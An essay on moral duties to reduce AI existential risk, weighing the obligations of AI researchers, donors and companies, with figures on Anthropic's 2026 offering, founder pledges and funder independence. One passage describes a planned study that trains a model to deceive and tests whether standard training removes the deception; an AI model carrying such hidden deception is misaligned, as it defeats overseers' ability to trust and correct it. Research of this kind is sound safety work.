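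Professional roles bring duties too. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, requires members to avoid harm and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems. But programmers don't have to join, and a member who breaks the code can lose only their membership, whereas a doctor can lose the right to practise. The duty also mainly concerns a member's own work, just as a surgeon must operate carefully but doesn't have to retrain as an anaesthetist because the hospital is short of them.

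A special ability to reduce a danger is a reason to give aid, not to make repair, since people can have that ability without having caused the danger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The family hadn't caused the difficult births but could have prevented many deaths by giving up some business, so if they did wrong, they failed in a duty to aid. Volvo, by contrast, let other car makers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

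Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write about who should share in the benefits of technology, but their points about ability also apply to risk. On one view of human rights they describe, states have the first duty to meet people's basic needs, and if states fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. On another, everyone has the duty from the start, but it is imperfect. On both views, ability helps determine who should act, and the help still counts as aid.

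### Three researchers

Consider three machine-learning researchers. One works at an AI company, making large models more capable, and owns shares in the company. Another works at a university and publishes methods that make such models cheaper to train. The third predicts crop diseases and has never worked on general-purpose AI, but safety teams would like to hire him.

| | Creates the risk | Profits from it | Has professional duties over it | Has rare skills |
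|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At an AI company** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **At a university** | Partly, if companies use his methods | Hardly | Yes, over his own methods | Yes |
| **In crop science** | No | Only through ordinary savings | No | Yes |

The company researcher can't treat AI safety as one good cause among others. At a minimum, he has to report the dangers he notices and refuse work he thinks is reckless, and he owes some of his time or earnings to reducing the risk he adds. He doesn't have to become a safety researcher to do this. He could also leave the company, though he might still owe something for his past work and his shares.

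What a university researcher owes depends on what he could foresee. If he publishes a way to halve the cost of training, he knows that AI companies will use it. They will decide for themselves what to build, which lessens his responsibility but doesn't remove it. Similarly, a chemist who publishes a cheap recipe for nerve gas can't put all the blame on whoever makes the gas. The researcher should at least consider the dangers before he publishes, and he might owe some work on making his methods safer. A colleague who uses machine learning to read medieval manuscripts has no such duties.

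The crop scientist owes only what his duty of beneficence requires, so he may choose another cause. The same is true of the researcher we began with, who would otherwise stay in an ordinary, well-paid job, if that job is working on film recommendations for a streaming service. But if his job is making the most powerful models more capable, he is in the same position as the company researcher, and we were wrong to assume that he has nothing to do with the danger.

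### Whether skill can require a change of career

If a passenger collapses on a plane, the only doctor on board has to help. Few people think she must also move to a country with too few doctors, though she would probably save more lives there. Her training makes her the one who has to act, but it doesn't increase how much she has to sacrifice. The same seems true of the crop scientist. If a safety team needed a result checked over a weekend and hardly anyone else could do it, he would need a good reason to refuse, but two years of his career is much more to ask.

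Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think we should weigh the helper's sacrifice against the good it could do. By that standard, two years are trivial compared with a catastrophe, but the same reasoning implies that the doctor should probably emigrate. They also cite the philosopher Richard Miller, who measures the helper's sacrifice in absolute terms, which better fits most people's judgement about the doctor. Skill alone can therefore create a duty to do small things that few others can do. It creates a duty to change career only in rare cases, when the need is acute and nobody else will meet it.

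Such cases are rare partly because most people are replaceable. Suppose a safety team has one vacancy, and the runner-up would do the job nine-tenths as well as the crop scientist. If the crop scientist takes it for two years, the team gains the equivalent of about ten weeks of his work, and the runner-up may do something useful elsewhere. The easier the crop scientist is to replace, the weaker the case that he has to take the job.

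People who build AI also appeal to replaceability when they say someone else would build the same model if they left. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George is an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on it, and if he refuses, a more zealous man will take the job. Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to accept, and that this advice ignores George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

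Williams seems right about responsibility, even if George should take the job. A getaway driver can't defend himself by proving that the gang had another driver waiting. Being replaceable weakens a duty to help much more than it weakens a duty not to harm. Even if the company researcher is right that his resignation would change very little, he may still owe something for his part in what the company does.

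### How the builders can reply

It is usually easy to tell which company trained an AI model and decided to release it, even though thousands of people contribute to a large model and it may seem that none of them has imposed a risk on anyone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a related worry that responsibility for AI agents that act on their own may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite". An agent might go on running after its owner dies, for example, or its owner might hide behind shell companies, but the company that trained the agent's model would usually still be easy to identify.

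A small share of responsibility can also matter when the harm is large enough. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, and one researcher were responsible for a millionth of that chance, his share would be eighty expected deaths. Someone who thinks the donor's one in twenty billion chance of averting a catastrophe is too small to count might say the same of the researcher's one in a hundred million chance of causing one. But the researcher can give that reply only if he would also accept it from the donor.

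In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered a claim by women who said that a drug called DES, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, had given them cancer. Many companies had made the drug, and the women couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed each manufacturer to be held liable in proportion to its share of the market. A government could divide the cost of AI safety work in a similar way, perhaps by what each company spends on training. But the court was dividing the cost of an injury that had already happened, while a government would have to collect the money before any extinction, because nobody would be left to sue afterward.

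The builders can also reply that the people AI endangers may share its benefits. This reply has some force, because shared benefits are part of what makes driving acceptable, but it is weaker for people who get the danger without the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people lack internet access, and an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Benefits also don't replace consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would do her good. Eight billion people can't each have a veto, so the nearest thing to their consent is probably permission from governments that are accountable to them.

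Some builders go further and say they reduce the danger overall. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic thought it couldn't lead on safety without building advanced models itself. One Anthropic researcher wanted to train a model to deceive, then see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. If careful companies learn such things before reckless ones need to know them, they may be more like firefighters who burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire than like the chemical plant.

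That could be true, but a careful company also gives its rivals another competitor to race against, and it is judging its own conduct. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude 4 Opus under the third level in 2025 without fully doing so. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth. It may have had good reasons for the change, but a promise that a company can revise on its own gives other people little protection. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says of companies that "you don't necessarily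 want them regulating themselves".

A company could be justified in building AI that puts people at risk and still owe those people a continued effort to reduce the risk. In a comparable example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the furniture.

### What Anthropic's founders have pledged

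Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is about 270 times what Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety in 2025.

The pledges by Anthropic's founders don't look much like the repayment of a debt. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that the company's filing describes them as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The founders also haven't settled when they will give or to whom. They may still have a moral duty to keep their word. But if they owe the money for endangering people, they owed it before they pledged it, and they aren't free to withdraw it or spend it on whatever cause they like.

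Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come close to accepting a duty based on profit. According to World Journal, he argued in January that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. That responsibility concerns lost jobs, not human survival. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has given $14 million to a study of unconditional cash payments. Such gifts may do a lot of good and might count towards a debt for economic harm, but they don't make a catastrophe less likely.

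The founders can also give away nearly all their shares and keep their voting power. Together they direct 50.1 per cent of the votes on shareholder matters, and each stays in the voting group by keeping 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held when the company went public. An independent trust will choose most of the board, so the founders don't have complete control, but they will still have a large say in how much risk the company takes, however much they donate.

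The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival AI developer, has recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". That would at least pay the people at risk, but $112 billion divided among eight billion people is $14 each. Paying someone $14 for a 1 per cent chance of death would value their life at $1,400. Cash can't settle a debt of this kind, and the founders would do more for the people they endanger by spending the money on reducing the danger.

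Anthropic has separately committed 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Because the company owns the fund outright, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns, as a charitable foundation would, though Anthropic says it will report on what the fund does. About half of the employees also take part in a scheme in which the company matches the equity they pledge, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

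### Paying a debt without buying the inspector

The owners of the chemical plant should pay for testing the river, because the testing is part of what they owe. But if they choose the laboratory and can withdraw its funding, the people downstream have less reason to trust the results.

AI safety organisations face the same problem. A policy that Anthropic announced in February 2026 requires outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still hope for a grant from its shareholders.

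Donors can have this effect without giving instructions. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that these organisations "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". Critics expect donors from the industry to favour research that companies welcome over campaigns to slow them down. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is weak evidence because her group got no money. Coefficient may have disagreed with the group's aims, though a funder with a stake in Anthropic would find it hard to prove that this was the reason.

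Coefficient and its main donors have responded by giving up the profit. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million later that year. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it would donate any equity it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies before the end of 2027, according to Manifund.

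Coefficient chooses these companies because it thinks they do important safety or biosecurity work, so the profits may not come from creating the risk. That may weaken the objection that profits from AI should pay for AI safety and not for bednets. A malaria charity is also a sensible recipient because it has no role in AI policy. But the arrangement removes only the financial interest. Semafor calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the main channels for the new AI fortunes, so Coefficient has another reason to stay on good terms with them.

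According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation, a funder with British and Swedish branches, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, and by August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million that year. Its policy protects its independence better than Coefficient's does, but it turns away some of the people who most clearly owe the money. Few other funders could afford to do the same because, as The Next Web points out, founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same handful of companies.

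Another solution is to take the money without letting the donors decide how to use it. A defendant's taxes help pay the judge, but people don't consider the judge compromised. If Anthropic's founders irrevocably gave a fixed sum to a safety fund, and had no power to appoint or remove its managers, the fund's grantees would have much less reason to please them. The founders could no longer choose when to give, how much or to whom, but people who owe a debt don't have that choice anyway. The managers would also need to sell the donated Anthropic shares quickly, because otherwise the fund would lose money whenever one of its grantees showed that an Anthropic model was dangerous.

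## Whether reducing existential risk is aid that anyone owes

Neither the crop scientist nor the donor has to make amends for the danger from AI, except perhaps for the $500 she made on AI shares. If they have a duty to support AI safety work, it is probably a duty to aid the people the work would protect. But writers on existential risk often have in mind trillions of people who don't exist yet, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can aid them. The question is much simpler for people alive now.

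### People alive now

A nurse who vaccinates ten thousand children against measles never learns which of them would have died without the vaccine, and most would have lived anyway. We still say she aided them, because she lowered each child's risk of death. Human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, so anyone who makes it less likely lowers everyone's risk in much the same way.

Suppose a programme of AI safety work cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.99. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the programme saves 820,000 lives in expectation, not counting anyone yet to be born. If it cost as much as Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025, each life would cost about $500, at most a fifth of what the best global health charities spend to save one.

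But I invented the 0.01-point reduction in risk, and every other number depends on it. Nobody has measured how much any safety programme lowers the chance of extinction. If the same money bought a reduction a hundred times smaller, each life saved would cost $50,000. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate comes to about $12,000 a life. At that rate, the donor's $5,000 would save on average 0.4 lives among people now living, compared with one or two through global health.

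The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would come soon. If it came in eighty years, most of the 8.2 billion would already have died of other causes. So, judged by the interests of living people, AI safety work is a form of aid, and an excellent one on optimistic assumptions, but it is less effective than bednets on cautious assumptions.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the interests of living people are enough to justify much more government spending. They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley assume that any of these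 disasters would kill at least five billion people, out of a world population of less than nine billion. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

By the same method, AI alone accounts for about 0.6 per cent. Ord estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he multiplied the two to get his figure of 10 per cent for AI. The first estimate now looks much too low. Someone who keeps the second but is nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive this century would put the risk from AI at almost 20 per cent.

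When American agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 34,000 of about 340 million Americans in expectation. A government that accepts the $10 million figure should therefore be willing to pay up to $340 billion for that cut, even if it gives no weight to foreigners or future generations.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this kind of argument to one based on future generations. Part of their reason is that governments following the latter would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They think that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much. It wouldn't justify spending much on things that do little for people alive now, such as refuges where survivors could start to rebuild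 civilisation. They say governments should pay for those only as far as living people want them to. Lundgren and Kudlek make a related argument in a 2024 article, that people can see existential risk should be reduced without thinking about the far future, just as they could see that slavery should end. The forum post *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making* summarises the article.

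When a government spends money on its own citizens' survival, the taxpayers are mostly buying protection for themselves. That isn't aid, so Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't show that the donor has a duty to give. But almost all the protection that her $5,000 buys goes to other people, so her gift is aid and can count towards her duty of beneficence, as a gift to a vaccination campaign would.

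### The chance of a very long life

Some philosophers hold a "person-affecting" view, on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. This view seems to make the far future irrelevant to the donor's decision, since she can't benefit people who don't exist and nobody alive now will live to see it. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen question whether nobody alive now will live that long. If medicine could stop ageing, people would die only of accidents and illness. At the 0.13 per cent yearly death rate of thirty-year-old Americans, a person would live about 770 years on average.

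They count anything more than a century away as the far future. If a thirty-year-old has more than an 8 per cent chance of getting such a treatment, most of the years she can expect to live are in the far future. At 8 per cent, she can expect to live about 107 more years instead of 50.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider a stronger claim, that the far future matters overwhelmingly more to a living person than the next century does, which they take to require 10,000 times as many expected years of life after the first century as during it. Even if the treatment were certain to work, her yearly risk of death would have to be at most one in a million. Freezing her brain in the hope of reviving it later wouldn't be enough, because an accident could still destroy it afterwards. A computer simulation of her brain might run for long enough, but it might not be conscious, and philosophers dispute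 whether she would survive as the simulation.

None of this gives the donor much of a selfish reason to support AI safety. A one in twenty billion chance of saving 770 years of her own life is worth about one extra second of life. The prospect of very long lives does make saving other people more valuable, but those people include a child with malaria, who might also live long enough to benefit from the treatment. So it doesn't clearly favour AI safety over bednets.

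### People who do not yet exist

A person comes from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so small changes in timing affect who is born. Southan points out that you can change who will exist just by crossing the street and making a stranger pause. The donor's gift will therefore affect who is alive in the year 3000. Even if the gift makes those people's lives happier, they won't be better off than they would have been without it, because without it they would never have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

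AI safety work might protect people who are already alive. It might also lead to a future with happier people in place of the less happy ones who would otherwise have lived. And if it prevents extinction, it allows people to exist when there would otherwise have been nobody. The last two effects are different because a world of happier people could be better than an equally large world of less happy ones, even if adding more happy people doesn't make the world better.

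In *Staking our future*, Mogensen mainly examines choices that lead to happier people existing instead of less happy ones. In one example, Hiroko is planning to have a child when she learns she has an infection. If she conceives now, the child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that being blind makes a life go less well, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. Many people think Hiroko ought to wait, yet if she doesn't, her blind child has no reason to wish she had. Mogensen agrees that it would be better to wait, but doubts that she is obliged to.

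He argues from two easier choices. Hiroko could permissibly have a blind child if the only alternative were having no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were having a sighted one. If so, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for her to have the blind child when she could have the sighted one.

Permissions don't always combine like this, as Mogensen admits. You may break a lunch date to save someone's life at great risk to yourself. You may stay home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the lunch date to play video games. The argument about Hiroko therefore isn't conclusive by itself, but anyone who thinks she must wait still has to explain why.

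One explanation is that Hiroko could create the same benefits without the harm by waiting. Mogensen replies that an option isn't generally obligatory just because it provides the same benefits without the harm. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients doesn't have to choose the one who would recover without pain. The comparison is imperfect, though, because both patients already exist and want to live. Choosing the one who will recover painlessly means letting the other die, whereas Hiroko doesn't let anyone die by waiting.

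Like Unruh, Mogensen thinks that some reasons justify an act without requiring it. If you could save a life at great risk to yourself, that would justify breaking a lunch date to do it, but you wouldn't be required to do it even if you would otherwise be playing video games. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of a person we could create is a reason of this kind, while their suffering can require us not to create them. This would explain why a couple may decide not to have a happy child, but must not conceive one whose whole life would be misery.

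If Mogensen is right, high stakes alone don't create a duty, whatever the stakes-sensitivity principle implies. Hiroko could face her choice a million times and choose permissibly each time, even though the total difference in value would be enormous. Preventing extinction so that happy people can exist looks even more like having a happy child. That aim would justify giving to AI safety when the donor might otherwise have had to do something else, but she could also permissibly decline. She would have a stronger duty to prevent AI from creating vast numbers of miserable lives, since those lives give reasons that require action. Southan adds that someone who declines to help the far future can't just play video games instead, because she still has duties to people alive now.

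I find this more convincing for one couple than for humanity as a whole. If one couple decides not to have children, other couples still can, but an AI catastrophe would leave nobody able to. Still, extinction might be objectionable for some reason other than denying anyone a benefit. If so, the duty to prevent it would not be a duty to aid.

### When each person gains very little

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran grants for the sake of argument that future people can have complaints against us, but argues that these complaints are too weak. She works within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, and we must compare their objections one at a time. A hundred people's headaches therefore never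 outweigh one person's death, because nobody experiences all hundred.

Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005 per cent chance of developing a fatal disease. Cheap pills would remove the risk for all of them. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is almost certain to cure him, but we can't afford both. The pills would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But Arthur will die if he isn't treated, so his complaint is much stronger than that of any one person left with a tiny risk of dying. Under contractualism, we should therefore treat him.

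Some contractualists look at outcomes instead of each person's prospects. They argue that about 5,000 people will die without the pills, and that each of them will have as strong a complaint as Arthur's. Curran replies that this works only if the risks are independent, so that some people get the disease and others don't. The risk of an AI catastrophe is shared, so either everyone dies or no one does. No one is certain to die without the safety work, so we have to discount each person's complaint to reflect how little the work changes the odds.

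Unlike the nurse, who almost certainly saved someone, the donor almost certainly won't save anyone with $5,000. On Curran's view, nobody could reasonably complain about losing a one in twenty billion chance of survival so that the donor could save a dying hospital patient. Curran even says that in many cases it would be wrong to choose the long-term project.

Curran recognises that the argument counts against some policies that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose that a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city, and that a government can pay either to make the city safe or to treat Donald, who is dying somewhere else. Contractualism seems to imply that it should treat Donald, which she calls "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite".

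One of her answers is to judge the whole programme instead of each project. A government that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save lives eventually, even if most of its projects prove unnecessary. But this justifies only programmes that are almost certain to save someone. It would not justify one with a 70 per cent chance of doing so, although such a programme seems well worth having. It could also justify a useless project just because it belonged to a successful programme.

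Her other answer is that preparing for disasters and reducing threats to the far future each have a small chance of saving anyone, but for different reasons. Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work, so the main uncertainty is whether a disaster will happen, and over a long enough period one probably will. With threats to the far future, she thinks, we doubt whether our efforts would make any difference, and a longer period doesn't remove that doubt.

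Neither answer fits AI safety well. The catastrophe can happen only once, so a programme that fails can't make up for it later. But the danger may come within decades, and some safety work might clearly reduce it. Suppose all AI safety work together lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. If the world abandoned the work, each living person could complain about an extra 2 per cent chance of death. That complaint would be four hundred times as strong as the complaint of anyone who needs a pill in Curran's example, but still much weaker than Arthur's. A strict contractualist would therefore give up all AI safety work to save Arthur, although the work would save 164 million living people in expectation.

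Mogensen says that no one should take seriously a view on which we must save one identified patient even if we could instead save billions with a vaccination campaign. He finds it plausible to give an identified person some priority over a statistical life, but not absolute priority. I agree. The same problem arises for Curran's view of catastrophic risk.

Her argument is more convincing about what the donor owes any one person. None of the eight billion people alive can claim that the donor owed them the money, because each lost at most a one in twenty billion chance of being saved. But an imperfect duty doesn't depend on anyone having such a claim, so the donor may still have that duty and fulfil it by supporting AI safety work.

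### Distance in time

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the first, even though the second would kill more people. He concludes that we have a stronger duty to save people who are closer to us in time.

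Lloyd also cites a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick in which the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to match one that saved 100 lives this year. This evidence is limited because respondents may have doubted that the later programme would work.

Lloyd tries to explain why time might matter by considering which events a person can still influence. The woman in the bunker and the people in the first town can influence nearly all the same events. The people in the second town can't influence anything that happens in the next seventy years. Lloyd thinks sharing a period creates a special tie, much as friendship or nationality can. But this tie seems a weak reason to favour someone, since I share a future with billions of strangers whose lives have little else in common with mine.

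On Lloyd's view, the duty to save people weakens the further in the future they live, but only down to a minimum strength. If it kept falling towards zero, we would eventually have to save one person today instead of a billion in the distant future, which he finds extremely implausible. The case for working on existential risk depends partly on how low the minimum is. In his example, $3,500 can save one person from malaria or add 500 people to the future by reducing the risk of a biological catastrophe. Malaria prevention comes first if the duty to save a far-future person is a little less than a five-hundredth as strong as the duty to save someone today. Lloyd considers a duty that weak reasonably plausible.

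The threshold is lower on the donor's figures. If her $5,000 could either add 5,000 future lives or save one or two living people, her duty to each far-future person would have to be thousands of times weaker than her duty to each living person before saving the living took priority. Lloyd's argument hardly affects the case based on people alive now, who would die if a catastrophe happened within the next few decades.

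Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* gives an example that suggests time doesn't matter in itself. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would still have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow's birthday. The same example counts against Lloyd's view. If the freeze came before the first missile was due to fire, the people in that town would be a thousand years further away, but it's hard to believe that their claim to rescue would be any weaker.

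Riedener still thinks that we should care less about people in the far future, for two other reasons. One is that we can't properly appreciate what will make their lives good. He gives the example of Leah, a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand Zen philosophy. There is something inauthentic about how she spends her life, even if Zen is valuable. People in a million years might enjoy art made with magnetic fields, or relationships unlike any that we know. Riedener thinks we would be much like Leah if we devoted our lives to promoting such things.

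The other reason is that our influence on people in the far future would be too accidental to add much meaning to our own lives. Riedener imagines Imani, whose mother Djamila teaches her, encourages her love of the accordion and helps her through difficult times. Her biological father, Egan, only donated sperm. Imani's good life is Djamila's achievement in a way that it isn't Egan's, even if he could have predicted it. Someone who funds AI safety and so helps a person a million years from now to live well is more like Egan.

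Riedener argues that choosing whom to help by what makes one's own life authentic or meaningful need not be self-indulgent. He gives the example of Kaya, an Eritrean politician committed to improving her country's schools, who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her salary to improve Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics, she may do so out of concern for her fellow Eritreans, not to make her own life more meaningful.

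This is persuasive when the difference is slight, but Riedener needs to show that authenticity and meaning matter even when the far future contains vastly more people. He suggests living people sometimes come first whatever the numbers, rather than proposing a fixed discount, which a large enough population would always outweigh. His reason is that a life spent always serving the distant future would alienate us from everything we can appreciate and directly affect. But he also says we should do considerably more for the far future than we do now, and that the United States should spend more on AI safety.

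Both of Riedener's reasons also depend on how different future lives will be. He assumes people's welfare consists partly of goods such as friendship and achievement, and that future versions of these will be unlike ours. If only pleasure and pain mattered, we would understand future welfare much better. We also know what extreme suffering is like, so a donor could authentically try to prevent it. And a researcher protecting his own children from a catastrophe within their lifetimes isn't in Leah's or Egan's position.

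### Whether strangers can demand help

A simpler objection applies to living and future people alike. Davis (2023) argues in *The Moral Status of Beneficence* that nobody is morally required to aid strangers unless she has voluntarily accepted such a duty. He develops an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagines that she is dying and only the touch of Henry Fonda's cool hand can save her. Thomson says she has no right to make him fly across the country to help her. If he only had to walk across the room, refusing would be indecent, but she says she would still have no right to his help. Davis concludes that Fonda isn't morally required to provide it.

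Like Mogensen, Davis distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. He thinks a stranger's need can justify giving up one's home or retirement savings, and he calls effective altruists moral heroes. He denies only that anyone can demand such sacrifices.

He mainly argues against the moderate view that we owe strangers something but not too much. He thinks this view rests on intuitions that are almost worthless as evidence. Self-interest can lead people to deny that they have demanding duties, the wish to look virtuous can lead them to say that they do, and political loyalties can distort either opinion. He thinks that without these intuitions, we have to choose between a very demanding duty and none.

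Davis retells the true story of Julia and Jeff, a young couple who gave away much of their money, to show how demanding a duty to aid strangers could be. Julia once asked Jeff to buy her a candied apple for about four dollars. She cried when she later realised that the money might have paid for a bednet or a deworming drug. Davis thinks her reaction makes sense if morality requires us to give whenever giving would do more good. If there is a duty to aid strangers at all, he suspects it is closer to this than to the moderate view.

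Davis himself relies on an intuition. He imagines an evil billionaire who offers to end world poverty if you let him murder you, and objects to moral theories that would require you to accept. Most people share that reaction, but it should count only if intuitions about sacrifice have some worth, and in that case so should the very common judgement that someone who lets a child drown to keep his suit dry has done something wrong.

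Davis also connects moral requirements with what other people may in principle prevent. If your failure to help is enough of my business for me to resent it, he asks, why isn't it enough of my business for me to stop you? But we often accept that resentment is justified when force isn't. I might reasonably resent a friend who never visits his dying father in the hospital, though I may not force him to go.

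Davis's view protects the researcher more clearly than the donor, because it is about a person's right to control his own body, and two years of work involve that. It doesn't cover property or whether the state should redistribute it. So although Davis thinks the donor isn't morally required to give, a government could tax her to pay for AI safety without contradicting his view. Under that view, she would also still be bound by a pledge, since she would have accepted that duty voluntarily.

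### Rights of people who are expected to exist

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) holds that future people have claims on us, which are stronger than a need for aid. Suppose we know that climate change will devastate the lives of people two thousand years from now, but we spend the money that could prevent this on trivial benefits for ourselves. A century later, another generation solves the problem, and nobody in the distant future suffers from it. Floris thinks we still wronged those distant people by choosing as we did, because we ignored their claims.

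If reducing existential risk is aid we owe to future people, they must have claims before they exist. Floris calls those who are sufficiently likely to exist "expected persons". He compares them with the dead, who no longer exist but can still give us reasons to act for their sake, as when we respect a dead woman's wishes.

Floris draws on Rahul Kumar to answer the non-identity problem, arguing that we can owe a duty to whoever will exist in the year 4000 without knowing or caring which individuals they will be. Similarly, a builder who installs dangerous wiring wrongs the future tenants of the house, whoever they are. But those tenants would have existed even if he had done the job properly, whereas the people in Floris's example would not have existed if we had chosen differently. So only those who think we can wrong someone without making them worse off will accept his answer.

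Floris doesn't think expected persons have the same moral status as living ones. Being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does, just as the opportunity to teach poor children is valuable only because teaching them is valuable. When a living person and an expected person have equally important interests, he gives priority to the living person. If the money for climate policy could instead feed people who are starving now, we should feed them. But a serious interest of future people can outweigh a trivial interest of ours. On this view, the donor may help hospital patients before supporting AI safety, but she would find it harder to justify spending the money on a holiday.

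If Floris is right, future people have rights, so we owe them more than charity, and our duties to them are perfect in Mill's sense. This applies most clearly to AI systems that could leave later generations poor, oppressed or in constant pain. It applies less clearly to extinction, which leaves no future person with a complaint. A right to come into existence would be much stranger than the rights Floris gives as examples, such as those to a sustainable environment and enough material resources. But it would also be odd if a generation could weaken future people's claims by making them less likely to exist.

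### Duties to the past and to humanity

Extinction may be wrong for reasons that don't depend on its effects on anyone in the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord appeals to the past as well, drawing on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. We have inherited languages, crops, medicines and laws from people we can't repay. Ord suggests we should preserve and improve this inheritance and pass it on. Extinction would also end our chance to make up for past injustices.

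A duty based on gratitude to past generations isn't a duty to aid. A woman who inherits her family's old farmhouse may feel she has to look after it out of gratitude to the people who built it, even if they are dead and she has no children. The non-identity problem doesn't affect her reason, because she isn't trying to make any future person better off. But it is harder to argue that she owes this to her ancestors, because they gave her the house without asking whether she wanted such a duty. Someone who inherited only debts might also reasonably feel less grateful.

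Ord also judges humanity as we would judge a single person. He thinks that in neglecting existential risks it lacks prudence and patience, like a reckless teenager who risks the rest of his life for an evening's excitement. This is a criticism of civilisation as a whole, and it doesn't establish what an individual donor has to do. She can be prudent and patient without giving anything to AI safety, and no gift of hers could make humanity prudent or patient.

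Riedener makes a religious argument in a separate paper on the ethics of Thomas Aquinas. For a Thomist, human beings have a purpose in God's creation, which they would frustrate by destroying themselves. Extinction through human action would therefore be a grave sin, whereas extinction by an asteroid would be a misfortune. The duty not to cause extinction would bind AI developers most directly, and they already have duties not to endanger people. Someone like the crop scientist, who doesn't contribute to the danger, would need a further reason to leave his job and help prevent it.

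Gratitude to the past applies to the donor more directly, and it gives her a reason to fund AI safety rather than the hospital, because extinction would destroy everything earlier generations left us. But Grotius listed gratitude, along with charity, among the things nobody may be forced to show, and she could show it in many other ways, such as paying to record a dying language or repair the farmhouse roof.

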